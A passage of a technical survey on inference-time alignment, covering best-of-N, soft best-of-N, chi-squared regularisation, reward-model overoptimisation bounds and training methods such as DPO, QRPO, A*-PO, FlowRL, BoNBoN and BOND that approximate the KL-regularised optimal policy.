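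*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) found in experiments that resampling reduced the variety of four-token sequences across the final particles. It therefore counts a run with K particles as yielding one usable response. A developer who wants ten independent responses would need to run the procedure ten times.

The effective sample size does not reveal this failure, because copies of one prefix can have equal weights. A better check is to record each particle's ancestor and count how many early prefixes still have descendants. If only one does after the first few sentences, its selection may have depended on one lucky draw or one error in Û. Repeating the run with a different random seed shows whether the same kind of opening survives again.

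Sequential Monte Carlo is most useful for long responses whose quality shows early, when π* changes each token's probability only moderately and a value network can recognise good prefixes. If quality shows only at the end, as in the satisfiability construction, the soft values of early prefixes are almost uninformative. A program that resamples only when weights become unequal then behaves like soft best-of-N, with extra computation for the value network. For short responses, or when the learned values are unreliable, drawing complete responses is safer because no response is discarded before the reward model has scored it.

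## Choosing N or β when the reward model is imperfect

In the previous sections, a better sampler was one that followed π* more closely. If the reward model's scores are wrong, a closer match can produce worse responses. Suppose the reward model scores response C in the three-response example at 1, but its true reward is 0. The scores of 0 for A and 0.5 for B are correct. At β = 0.25, the expected true reward is 0.237 for soft best-of-10, 0.183 for soft best-of-100, which follows π* much more closely, and 0.175 for π* itself.

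As N grows, best-of-N first improves and then gets worse. Its expected true reward is 0.125 with one draw, 0.309 with six, 0.240 with 14 and 0.003 with 100, while the expected score from the reward model climbs from 0.175 to 0.997. Lowering β has a similar effect on π*, whose true reward peaks at 0.200 near β = 0.38 and falls to 0.016 at β = 0.1. Researchers call this overoptimisation or reward hacking.

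### Why errors on rare responses matter most

If the reward model overestimates a response by δ, the response's weight in π* grows by a factor of exp(δ/β), however rare the response is. Labelled data usually come from the reference policy or a similar model, so they contain few examples of rare responses. Suppose one kind of response has a reference probability of 0.001, so that ten thousand labelled responses would include about ten of that kind. If the reward model scores this kind at 1 when its true reward is 0, and correctly scores everything else at 0, its mean squared error is only 0.001. At β = 0.1, π* would return this kind of response 95.7% of the time.

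Huang and colleagues build their analysis of best-of-N on this difference between typical and selected responses. Let r(y) be the modelled reward, g(y) the true reward, and ε² the average of (r(y) − g(y))² under the reference policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the responses that a policy π returns satisfies

average of |r − g| under π ≤ ε √C(π), where C(π) = Σ_y π(y)² / π_ref(y).

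C(π), which this section calls average coverage, is the average of π/π_ref over the policy's own responses. It equals 1 for the reference policy. In the example, ε² = 0.05 and π* at β = 0.25 has an average coverage of 5.9, so the limit is 0.54. The actual average error is 0.517.

*The Tilted Sampling Problem* (Pedramfar and Ravanbakhsh, 2026) bounds the loss in the KL-regularised objective, also using squared uncertainty about the reward. However, it averages the squared uncertainty over responses from the learner's policy, and this average can be much larger than the one over reference responses.

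### The best N and its limits

Since best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely, its average coverage is at most N and its average error at most ε√N. More draws also make it likelier that at least one response is good. Huang and colleagues combine the two effects in a bound on regret, which is how far the expected true reward falls short of that of some better policy π°. Up to a constant factor, with rewards between 0 and R_max, the regret is at most

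R_max C(π°) log(R_max/ε) / N + ε√N,

provided that N is at least a constant times C(π°) log(R_max/ε). If the reward model is exact, only the cost of too few draws remains. Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, restate this case as a cost of about C(π°)/η draws for a regret of η.

The two parts of the bound are about equal when

N ≈ ( R_max C(π°) log(R_max/ε) / ε )^(2/3),

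and the regret is then of order (R_max C(π°) ε² log(R_max/ε))^(1/3). For instance, take R_max = 1, C(π°) = 10 and ε = 0.01, and ignore constants and logarithms. The best N is 100, and each part of the bound is 0.1. With 10,000 draws, the cost of too few draws falls to 0.001, but the cost of errors rises to 1, the whole range of the reward. A reward model with an eighth of the error would allow four times as many draws and reduce the regret to a quarter.

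Huang and colleagues also prove that these rates cannot be improved in general. For any N, there is a problem with low average coverage on which best-of-N has a regret of order ε√N, and one on which its regret is at least of order ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. The hard problem can differ for each N, so a particular prompt may still have a good N, but a developer who knows only ε and C(π°) cannot choose an N that guarantees a smaller regret. By comparison, the lower bound they prove for all methods is ε√C(π°)/4, proportional to ε. With the numbers above and without the factor of 1/4, this is 0.03 rather than 0.1.

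Best-of-N does nearly as well as any method when the largest value of π°/π_ref is small, not just its average. Suppose the true reward is 0 or 1, and π° returns only correct answers, in proportion to their reference probabilities. If the reference policy succeeds with probability p, the ratio is 1/p for every correct answer, so its largest value and its average are equal. Choosing N to be about log(R_max/ε)/p is then nearly optimal. For p = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 46 draws.

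### Replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty

Since average coverage controls the damage from reward errors, a natural alternative is to penalise it directly. Huang and colleagues maximise the expected modelled reward minus β times the chi-squared divergence, which they define as (C(π) − 1)/2. Setting the derivative to zero, with a multiplier λ to make the probabilities sum to one, gives

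π(y) = π_ref(y) × max(0, r(y) − λ) / β.

A response's probability relative to the reference policy rises linearly with its reward above the threshold λ, and is zero below it. The value of λ is set so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the example, at β = 0.25, λ is −0.075 and the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.210, 0.575 and 0.215. At β = 0.1, λ is 0.25 and the probabilities are 0, 0.625 and 0.375.

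The two penalties can differ in how strongly they optimise at the same β, so they should be compared at equal expected modelled reward. This reward is 0.50 for both the chi-squared policy at β = 0.25 and the KL-regularised policy at β = 0.377. At these settings, the KL-regularised policy returns C 30% of the time and the chi-squared policy returns it 21.5% of the time. If C is worthless, the KL-regularised policy has a true reward of 0.20 and the chi-squared policy has a true reward of 0.29.

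The reason for choosing this penalty follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. Because a product of two numbers is at most half the sum of their squares, every policy satisfies

expected true reward ≥ expected modelled reward − ε√C(π) ≥ expected modelled reward − βC(π)/2 − ε²/(2β).

The chi-squared policy maximises the last expression, so it has the best guaranteed reward of this form. Its regret against π° is therefore at most ε√C(π°) + βC(π°)/2 + ε²/(2β). Setting β = ε/√C(π°) reduces this bound to 2ε√C(π°), which matches, up to a constant factor, the lower bound that holds for all methods.

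The earlier argument for sampling from π* relied on a stricter assumption, that the average of exp(δ/β) under the reference policy is at most 1. With the error on C, that average is 3.7 at β = 0.25, which violates the assumption. A small mean squared error still allows large errors on rare responses, and Huang and colleagues report that in that case no choice of β gives the KL-regularised policy the same guarantee.

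### Sampling from the chi-squared policy

The threshold λ is the value at which max(0, r − λ)/β averages 1 under the reference policy. A program can estimate λ by drawing N responses and solving the same equation for their average, which decreases as λ rises. It sorts the rewards, solves for λ with every draw included, and then drops the lowest-scoring draws from the sum, solving again until all the remaining draws lie above λ. With seven As, two Bs and one C in ten draws, the estimate at β = 0.1 is 0.333, while the true value is 0.25.

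Rejection sampling then accepts each draw with probability max(0, r − λ)/(R_max − λ). The average number of draws per accepted response is (R_max − λ)/β, which is at most 1 + R_max/β. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, this average is at most 11, and in the example it is 7.5. The corresponding worst case for π* grows exponentially with R_max/β and is about 22,000 draws for the same rewards and β.

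The chi-squared method's guarantee can still require more draws than best-of-N. With C(π°) = 10 and ε = 0.01, the recommended β is 0.0032, so the method needs about 300 draws where best-of-N would use 100. Huang and colleagues prove that every method that reaches the optimal regret needs at least on the order of 1/ε draws. The advantage of the chi-squared method is that N and β have separate roles. Once N is large enough for a given β, more draws cannot raise the regret above the guarantee, although performance can still fall if it was better than guaranteed. The developer still has to choose β, and the recommended value depends on ε and C(π°), which are usually unknown.

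### Experiments with weak and strong reward models

Huang and colleagues tested the chi-squared method in 2025 with language models from 2023 and 2024. The table shows results for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model from 2024, as the percentage increase in accuracy over the model alone. Of the four reward models, OASST was the smallest, with 1.4 billion parameters, and the weakest, and ArmoRM was the largest.

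| Task and reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Chi-squared method |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, OASST | −5.61 | +0.87 |
| GSM8K, Gemma-RM | +4.10 | +5.61 |
| GSM8K, Llama-RM | +12.12 | +12.03 |
| GSM8K, ArmoRM | +13.12 | +12.44 |
| MATH, ArmoRM | +21.72 | +26.72 |

With OASST, selecting from 8,192 responses was worse than generating one response. With ArmoRM, best-of-N did slightly better than the chi-squared method on GSM8K, though the margins of error overlap, as they do for most pairs in the full results. Huang and colleagues suspect that the differences are small because these tasks have correctness rewards, for which their theory predicts that best-of-N is nearly optimal. The comparison used the best β for the chi-squared method but a fixed N for best-of-N, so it shows the harm of a very large N more clearly than any advantage of the chi-squared method over best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

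*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) argues that the chi-squared penalty is too conservative, because it discourages all unusual responses whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. Yu, Wu and Block instead subtract an uncertainty penalty from each response's score. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses, and use its squared prediction error on a new response as the penalty. They trained this network only on GSM8K, generated responses with Llama 3.2 3B and scored them with OASST. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

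| Task | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | Reward and penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the loss on GSM8K. On the other two tasks, choosing the least unusual response and ignoring the reward score did better than combining the two criteria. These results are weak evidence of how the penalty would work with a good reward model, because OASST's scores were harmful on those two tasks at large N.

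### What soft best-of-N guarantees

A larger β makes soft best-of-N less dependent on the highest scores. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, bound its regret against a policy that always returns a response with the highest true reward. They first convert both rewards to quantiles. Let C_r and C_g be one divided by the total reference probability of the responses with the highest modelled and true reward, respectively. The regret is at most

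√ε_β (√C_r + √C_g) + √( 2 log(1 + (C_r − 1)/N) ) + β log C_g,

where ε_β = β log( average of exp((r − g)²/β) under the reference policy ).

For large β, ε_β is close to the mean squared error. As β approaches zero, it approaches the largest squared error on any response, so lowering β increases the part of the bound due to reward errors while reducing the part due to randomness, β log C_g. The bound does not grow with N, unlike the best-of-N bound from Huang and colleagues. But when β = 0, which gives best-of-N, a single response with a large reward error is enough to make the bound useless.

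The guarantee is weak even in small problems. With C_r = C_g = 20, β = 0.1 and N = 1,000, the upper bound on regret is 0.49 for a perfect reward model and 0.94 if √ε_β is 0.05, where the worst possible regret is 1. For ordinary text, C_r and C_g can be extremely large. Aminian and colleagues show that, for some β, soft best-of-N has a smaller upper bound than best-of-N if the largest error is far enough above the typical one. A smaller bound doesn't guarantee less regret, but they also tested both methods on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, with a language model as the judge of harmlessness. With a weak reward model, best-of-N became worse at large N, and soft best-of-N reduced this decline.

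### Tuning against a trusted score

The theoretical choices of N and β depend on unknown quantities, so a developer needs some responses with more reliable scores. These can come from people, a correctness check, or a judge model that takes too much computation to use on every draw. HedgeTune, a method from Khalaf and colleagues, uses such a set once to choose the setting. It converts each modelled reward to its quantile u and treats the trusted score as a function g(u). The expected trusted score of best-of-N is then the integral of g(u) N u^(N−1), and its derivative with respect to N is zero when

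∫ g(u) (1 + N log u) u^(N−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1.

A standard root-finder solves this equation for N, and HedgeTune rounds the answer to a whole number.

The derivative of π*'s expected true reward with respect to 1/β is the covariance of the true and modelled rewards under π*. Lowering β therefore helps as long as responses with higher modelled rewards also tend to be better. In the example, the covariance reaches zero at β = 0.38, where the expected true reward peaks. For soft best-of-N, HedgeTune averages the same covariance within sets of N draws, using quantiles as the modelled rewards.

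The expected true reward can change direction more than once as N grows, although Khalaf and colleagues state that it changes at most once for any bounded true reward. Suppose a response has a true reward of 1 if its modelled quantile is between 0.74 and 0.99 or above 0.9999, and 0 otherwise. The expected true reward of best-of-N is then 0.25 at N = 1, 0.82 at N = 20, 0.10 at N = 1,000 and almost 1 at N = 100,000. The claim holds if a response's true reward rises and then falls with its modelled quantile. Otherwise, a root of the equation may be a minimum or a lower peak, so it is safer to calculate the whole curve.

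In one test, the reward model was wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 responses to a single prompt. Once N reached about 50, soft best-of-N with a tuned β had a true reward about 10% higher than best-of-N. Another test used small reward models trained on preferences from a larger one, which served as the true reward. When overoptimisation occurred, tuning β recovered the peak true reward. When a reward model's scores ran consistently against the true reward, the best choice was to use the reference policy unchanged.

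### How far a given amount of preference data can go

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (September 2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias measure how the best achievable reward depends on M, the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. They took the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true rewards and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then compared best-of-N with exponential weighting, which is soft best-of-N applied to the whole pool.

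Under both methods, the peak true reward grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest reward model with noise-free labels, this form explained 99.2% of the variance for best-of-N and 99.1% for exponential weighting. With noisy labels, it explained between 94.7% and 96.3%. For the smallest reward model, the data could not distinguish √(log M) from log M, but both fitted far better than √M. Under either form, each tenfold increase in comparisons raises the peak by no more than the previous one did.

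Their theory models true rewards as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ. It implies that no policy with a KL divergence of K from the reference can gain more than

σ √( 2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)) ),

where p is the fraction of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. They recommend a divergence of about log(pM), since further optimisation cannot raise this limit. The recommendation leaves a wide range for N. The gain they prove to be achievable stops growing at about log(p√(2M)), and best-of-N has a divergence of about log N − 1, so the right N could be proportional to anything from √M to M. The value of p is also unknown for real text.

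Aouad and colleagues chose the N and β that gave the highest true reward on the same prompts they used to report the gains, so those gains may be slightly too high. A developer without trusted scores could not find these peaks. The similar growth under both methods suggests that the reward model's training data limit both in much the same way.

### Signs that N is too large or β too small

Overoptimisation does not show up in the modelled reward, which keeps rising as N grows or β falls. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that it may not show up in accuracy on ordinary comparisons either. In the example where C is worthless, the reward model correctly ranks 93% of reference pairs that differ in true quality, yet best-of-100 returns C 99.4% of the time.

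The clearest sign is a trusted score that falls while the modelled reward rises. A developer can check every N with one pool of M scored responses per prompt. If the responses are in increasing order of modelled reward, the one in position i is the best of a random subset of N with probability

binom(i − 1, N − 1) / binom(M, N).

Averaging the trusted scores with these probabilities gives an unbiased estimate for each N up to M. For β, the weights are proportional to exp(r/β). The results should come from prompts that the developer did not use to choose N or β.

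The pool of reference responses has to be much larger than N. Half of the responses that best-of-1,000 returns come from the top 0.07% of the reference distribution, which is about seven responses in a pool of 10,000. Trusted labels are therefore most useful near the top of the ranking. If trusted scores stop rising with the modelled reward there, N is too large or β too small.

With only a few labels, a developer can compare the response with the highest reward among N draws with the one with the highest reward among a quarter of those draws. The two are the same response a quarter of the time, so raters need to judge only the remaining prompts. If they prefer the responses from the smaller set, N is too large. A rise in Yu, Wu and Block's uncertainty measure as N grows is weaker evidence of this, since an unusual response may also be unusually good.

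These checks are best done separately for each kind of task, because an average over tasks would hide differences between them. With the same language model and reward model, accuracy at N = 512 was lower than at the best N by 7.7 percentage points on GSM8K and 15.6 on BIG-Bench Hard.

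## Training a model to stand in for the optimal policy

For a fixed reward and β, the samplers described so far repeat their computation for every answer. Training instead does most of the computation once, by adjusting a language model's parameters θ until its distribution π_θ is close to π*. Each answer then takes a single draw from the trained model.

Sampling from the trained model doesn't require Z, because a language model's token probabilities already sum to one at each step. To match π* exactly, the model would have to add (U(sv) − U(s))/β to the reference policy's log probability for each token v after each prefix s, so its parameters would have to encode the soft value U of every prefix. Trained networks do this only approximately.

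### Why policy-gradient training never needs Z

Since J(π_θ) equals β log Z − β KL(π_θ || π*), any change to θ that raises J lowers the divergence from π*. Policy-gradient methods draw responses from the current model and follow the gradient

∇J = average over y from π_θ of ( r(y) − β log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)) ) ∇ log π_θ(y).

A program can compute every quantity on the right. The average of ∇ log π_θ(y) is zero because the probabilities always sum to one, so subtracting a constant from the adjusted reward in the brackets doesn't change the average gradient. The term β log Z can be left out because it is such a constant. Practitioners usually subtract a constant called a baseline, because a well-chosen one makes the gradient less noisy.

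Korbak and colleagues derive the same objective from Bayesian inference. If the rewards are shifted so that none is positive, exp(r(y)/β) lies between 0 and 1 and can serve as the probability that response y passes a test. A response sampled from the reference policy passes with probability Z, and π* is the distribution of the responses that pass. By Jensen's inequality, log Z is at least J(π_θ)/β for every π_θ. This lower bound, J(π_θ)/β, is called the evidence lower bound, and fitting a distribution by raising it is called variational inference. The test is the same as the acceptance step of rejection sampling, so training fits a network to the responses that a rejection sampler would accept, without running the sampler.

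The model still has to sample good responses during training. In the three-response example, it starts as the reference policy, so a batch of ten draws often contains no C and gives no direct information about it. As training raises C's probability, later batches contain it more often. But if the reference policy produces a good answer only once in a billion draws, the model may never sample one during training.

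### Fitting reward-weighted samples

A developer can also draw responses from the reference policy, weight each by exp(r/β), and fine-tune the model to maximise the weighted sum of log π_θ(y). *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* shows that, for a fixed prompt, this minimises the forward KL, KL(π* || π_θ). The weighted sum is, on average, proportional to the mean of log π_θ(y) under π*, and the constant factor, which includes Z, does not change which θ is best. Policy-gradient training instead minimises the reverse KL, KL(π_θ || π*).

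With many prompts, however, each prompt's divergence counts in proportion to its Z. For a correctness reward at β = 0.1, Z is 221 if the reference policy succeeds 1% of the time and about 11,000 if it succeeds half the time, so the easier prompt has about 50 times the influence. Training therefore favours easy prompts unless the network can match π* on every prompt. Rescaling the weights to sum to one for each prompt removes the imbalance, but this amounts to estimating Z from a few draws, with the errors described earlier.

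### When the network cannot represent π*

The two divergences have the same minimum if the network can represent π*, but otherwise they can lead to very different policies. Suppose a response consists of two words, each in British or American spelling, and the network cannot make the second word's spelling depend on the first. The reference policy chooses each spelling at random, the reward is 1 if the spellings match and 0 otherwise, and β = 0.25.

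| Policy | Both British | Both American | Mixed | Objective | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π* | 0.491 | 0.491 | 0.018 | 0.831 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest reverse KL | 0.958 | 0.0005 | 0.042 | 0.663 | 0.67 | 3.09 |
| Lowest forward KL | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.33 | 0.60 |

Minimising the reverse KL gives a policy that nearly always writes consistent British spelling (or American, depending on how training starts). The forward KL heavily penalises leaving out either style, so its minimiser keeps both and mixes them half the time. That policy is the same as the reference policy, so reward-weighted fine-tuning would not improve the model here.

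A real language model can easily keep its spelling consistent, so the differences may be much smaller in practice. Korbak and colleagues cite generative distributional control, which minimises the forward KL, as performing about as well as KL-regularised reinforcement learning. In experiments with Qwen3 models, *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* found that reward-weighted fine-tuning performed about as well as standard baselines.

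### Losses that use the formula directly

Several methods use regression or classification to fit a model π_θ to the formula for π*. When π_θ = π*, βℓ(y) equals r(y) − β log Z for every response y, where ℓ(y) = log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)). If Z were known, one could train the model to make the two sides equal. The methods in the table differ mainly in how they handle the unknown Z.

| Method | Treatment of Z | Loss |
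|---|---|---|
| DPO | Cancels it between a preferred response y₁ and a rejected response y₂ | −log σ( βℓ(y₁) − βℓ(y₂) ) |
| Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) | Makes it known by replacing the reward with its quantile F | ( F(y) − 1 − β log β − βℓ(y) )² |
| A*-PO | Estimates V = β log Z from reference draws | ( r(y) − V − βℓ(y) )² |
| FlowRL | Learns log Z as a function of the prompt | w ( log Z_φ + ℓ(y)/T − r̂(y)/β )² |

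In FlowRL's loss, T is the response's length in tokens, r̂ is a rescaled reward, and w corrects for responses drawn from a slightly older version of the model.

An accurate Z matters much more when the model trains on a fixed set of responses than when it trains on fresh samples from the current model. With fresh samples, the gradient of A*-PO's loss is, on average, proportional to the policy gradient, and V acts only as a baseline, so any constant in its place gives the right average direction. With a fixed set, errors in V no longer average out. At β = 0.01, an error of 0.1 in V changes the target probability of every response by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000.

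### Fixed responses: DPO and QRPO

DPO removes the constant but constrains only ratios of probabilities. In the three-response example, suppose the data compare only B with C. A policy that assigns the three responses probabilities of 0.900, 0.040 and 0.060 has the same ratio of C to B as π*, so it minimises the expected loss. Yet it diverges from π* by 1.51 nats, more than the reference policy's 0.96. Gui and colleagues observed this kind of failure with a similar pair loss. Training could lower the probability of both responses as long as the worse one fell further, and the lost probability tended to go to very long responses.

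Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO, which gives each response its own target, with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, training 225 models with each method. REBEL fits the difference between two rewards, which also cancels Z. SimPO is a pair method that divides log probabilities by length. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The chat columns give length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge, after training on two datasets. The last column gives the average percentage of tests that the model's solutions to LeetCode programming problems passed.

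| Method | Chat, Magpie-Air data | Chat, UltraFeedback data | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 18.1 | 18.1 | 20.9 |
| DPO | 47.7 | 39.4 | 30.2 |
| REBEL | 46.3 | 39.5 | 26.1 |
| SimPO | 49.2 | 47.0 | 22.3 |
| QRPO | 50.6 | 49.8 | 32.7 |

With a Mistral model the differences were smaller, and on UltraFeedback QRPO, DPO and SimPO all scored 38.8%.

These results support QRPO as a training method, but they don't show that its models come close to the optimal policy for quantile rewards. The best chat models used only one to three reference responses per prompt to estimate quantiles. With one reference response, the estimate is always 0 or 1, but it is right on average, so the noise can cancel over many examples. Most of the best models for all four methods were also trained with a very weak penalty, such as β = 0.003. At that value, a response with an estimated quantile of 0 has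 a target probability e^327 times smaller than its reference probability. Training seems very unlikely to get near such targets.

### The model's own responses: A*-PO and FlowRL

A*-PO, from *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, estimates V from eight responses per prompt sampled from the reference policy, and needs only one new response per prompt during training. The paper compares it with two standard policy-gradient methods, PPO and GRPO. PPO trains a second network to supply the baseline, while GRPO draws several responses per prompt and compares their rewards. The table gives results for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on competition mathematics, with accuracy measured on MATH500.

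| Method | Training time, hours | Accuracy, % | Reported KL from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 62.8 | – |
| PPO | 20.5 | 74.4 | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 20.2 | 73.2 | 0.172 |
| A*-PO | 11.0 | 76.2 | 0.078 |

With smaller models, A*-PO was about as accurate as the others and still the fastest. Its time includes the reference draws.

The experiments used β = 0.5 to estimate V but β = 0.001 in the loss. With this mismatch, the target probabilities no longer sum to one, so no policy can make the loss zero on every response. On fresh responses the mismatch affects only the baseline, so the average gradient still moves the policy towards π* for β = 0.001. If training takes several steps on the same batch, the mismatch can also change the direction of the average gradient.

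*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) adapts A*-PO to responses from an older copy of the model. It uses the copy as the reference policy and estimates V from a group of the copy's responses. The estimate approaches the group's highest reward as β falls and its average reward as β grows. Each update to the copy also changes the reference policy, so the exponential weights compound over training and the final target is not π* for the original model.

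*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) learns the normalising constant along with the policy, by adding a small network that takes the prompt and outputs log Z_φ. It sets β to 1/15 in the convention used here. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with FlowRL scored 48.4%, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, FlowRL scored 35.6%, PPO 32.0% and GRPO 32.5%, although FlowRL was ten points behind GRPO on one of the six benchmarks. A language model also judged FlowRL's solutions to be almost twice as varied as PPO's.

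Zhu and colleagues prove that their basic loss and the reverse KL have equivalent average gradients, so KL-regularised policy-gradient training already matches a distribution. The gains they attribute to matching a distribution instead of maximising reward may therefore come from the strength of the penalty and other details of the loss. Dividing ℓ(y) by the length also changes the target. For the same reward, an exact fit would give a 1,000-token response ten times the log ratio of a 100-token response. Rescaling rewards by their standard deviation within each group makes the effective β differ between prompts.

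The learned constant seems to contribute little. When Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced it with random numbers in *GFlowRL*, average accuracy was 36.2%, compared with 35.6% for the learned version. The baseline argument largely explains this, since a number chosen independently of the response averages out when the responses are fresh, although dividing by length makes the cancellation inexact. A bad baseline still adds noise. In a published FlowRL training log, Liu and colleagues found that the size of the gradient exceeded a million on 55 of 421 steps.

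One method replaces log Z with the average of r(y)/β − ℓ(y) over the model's current responses. The expected value of this average is J(π_θ)/β, which equals log Z minus the model's remaining divergence from the optimal policy, so it underestimates log Z but works as a baseline. With this and two other changes to stabilise training, a 14-billion-parameter model reached a rating of 2048 on Codeforces, a programming contest site, compared with 1904 for FlowRL.

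### Imitating best-of-N

Two methods train a model to reproduce best-of-N in a single draw. Their target is the best-of-N distribution, so even perfect training would generally not give π*.

Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, draws N responses per prompt and keeps the best, y₊, and the worst, y₋. Its loss is a weighted sum of two terms:

−α log π_θ(y₊) + (1 − α) ( ℓ(y₊) − ℓ(y₋) − c )², where c = (N − 1)(1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/(N − 1)).

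The first term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the best responses, and minimising it minimises the forward KL from best-of-N. The constant c is the average of ℓ(y₊) − ℓ(y₋) under exact best-of-N, which is 18.15 for N = 8.

Best-of-N does not minimise the second term, although Gui and colleagues state that it minimises both. The difference ℓ(y₊) − ℓ(y₋) varies from pair to pair under best-of-N, and the squared term penalises that variation. For N = 8 and untied rewards, best-of-N has an average squared error of 74. The error is 2.6 for a policy that multiplies the reference probabilities of all responses in the top half by a factor e^18.15 times as large as the factor it uses for the bottom half. That policy wins 75% of comparisons with the reference policy, while best-of-8 wins 88.9%.

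The combination still worked well in dialogue and summarisation experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. Fine-tuning on the best responses alone improved the model only slightly. A BoNBoN model trained with N = 8 won about 85% of dialogue comparisons. At comparable win rates, DPO and a similar pairwise method in some cases nearly doubled the average response length.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, combine both directions of KL. If P_N is the best-of-N distribution, their objective is to minimise

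(1 − κ) KL(P_N || π_θ) + κ KL(π_θ || P_N), with κ between 0 and 1.

The first part is again fine-tuning on the best draws. The second is KL-regularised policy-gradient training, with the log of the response's quantile as the reward and a penalty strength of 1/(N − 1). On a news summarisation task with N = 4, 8 and 16, κ = 0.5 reduced both divergences effectively, whereas minimising only one left the other higher. Setting κ = 0.5 also raised the average log quantile about as much as κ = 1 did, and more than κ = 0 did.

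A large N would require many draws per training prompt. Sessa and colleagues avoid this by repeatedly training the model to imitate best-of-2 of a recent copy of itself. Best-of-2 applied to best-of-2 gives best-of-4, so ten exact rounds would give best-of-1,024. Their practical version draws one response from the current model and two from the copy. The policy-gradient part uses a reward of −log 16 if the model's response scores below both of the copy's responses and 0 otherwise. A response of median quality scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −log 2, the correct log quantile.

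With a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, this version earned more reward at a given divergence than ordinary policy-gradient training did at any of four penalty strengths from 0.001 to 1. The developer doesn't have to choose N in advance, but the target keeps moving towards higher rewards, so they have to decide when to stop training. With an imperfect reward model, that decision is equivalent to choosing N.

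### When training is worth its cost

The choice between training a model and sampling depends mainly on the number of queries. Suppose training takes as much computation as generating a million responses. If the trained model is as good as best-of-16, it saves 15 draws per query and makes up for the training computation after about 67,000 queries. If it replaces a sampler that needs 1,000 draws per query, it does so after about 1,000 queries. For a few hundred difficult prompts, sampling usually takes less computation.

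Sampling is easier to adapt than a trained model when the reward or β changes. A sampler can apply a new reward to the next query, and can even reuse responses it has already drawn, but a trained model needs further training. If each customer wants a different balance between helpfulness and brevity, training a separate model for each is rarely practical.

Training also requires access to the model's weights, or a provider that offers a suitable fine-tuning service. Methods that select among whole responses need only text and scores, so they also work when a developer can reach the model only through a provider's interface.

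A developer can combine the approaches by drawing from the trained model and weighting each draw in proportion to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/π_θ(y). If π_θ is close to π*, a few draws are enough. But a model that has lost part of the distribution can be a worse source of draws than the reference policy. In the spelling example, rejection sampling takes about two draws per accepted response when it draws from the reference policy, but about 1,090 when it draws from the policy with the lowest reverse KL, because that policy almost never writes consistent American spelling.

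### Measuring the remaining gap

The remaining divergence is

KL(π_θ || π*) = log Z − J(π_θ)/β.

A developer can estimate J by averaging the adjusted reward over the model's own responses, ideally on prompts not used in training. Log Z is harder to estimate, because estimates from reference draws are usually too low, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. In the three-response example, J/β for π* is 1.66. Ten reference draws that include no C might give an estimate of 2.7 for Z, and the gap would then appear to be −0.67 nats. A clearly negative gap shows that the estimate of Z is wrong, but a small positive gap doesn't show that the model is close to π*.

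Exact samples from π* avoid the problem. The average of r(y)/β − ℓ(y) over those samples, minus its average over the model's samples, equals the sum of the forward and reverse KL, because Z cancels in the subtraction. For the mostly British policy, this sum is 3.76 nats. Rejection sampling can supply the exact samples on prompts where it accepts often enough, but the model may do worse on other prompts.

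For a correctness reward, the reference policy's success rate is enough to calculate Z. At β = 0.001, β log Z is at least 0.979 on any problem that the reference policy solves at least once in a billion attempts. The A*-PO model solved 76.2% of MATH500, so its average objective value was at most 0.762. If the reference policy met that threshold on every problem, the trained model's average KL divergence from π* was over 200 nats. Training clearly improved accuracy, but the resulting model is far from π* for the β in its loss.

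A low training loss would not have ruled this out. A policy that always writes both words in British spelling has an adjusted reward of 0.653 on every response it produces, so a squared loss that takes its constant from the model's own responses is exactly zero. Yet the policy's reverse KL is 0.71 nats and its forward KL is infinite. Liu and colleagues likewise say that their zero-loss result characterises the desired solution but does not guarantee that training reaches it.

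With DPO, a very low loss can be a sign of error. If labellers prefer C to B 62% of the time, π* has an average loss of 0.66 on that pair. A training loss far below this means the model has fitted the particular labels in its data and moved the probability ratio between C and B beyond its value under π*.
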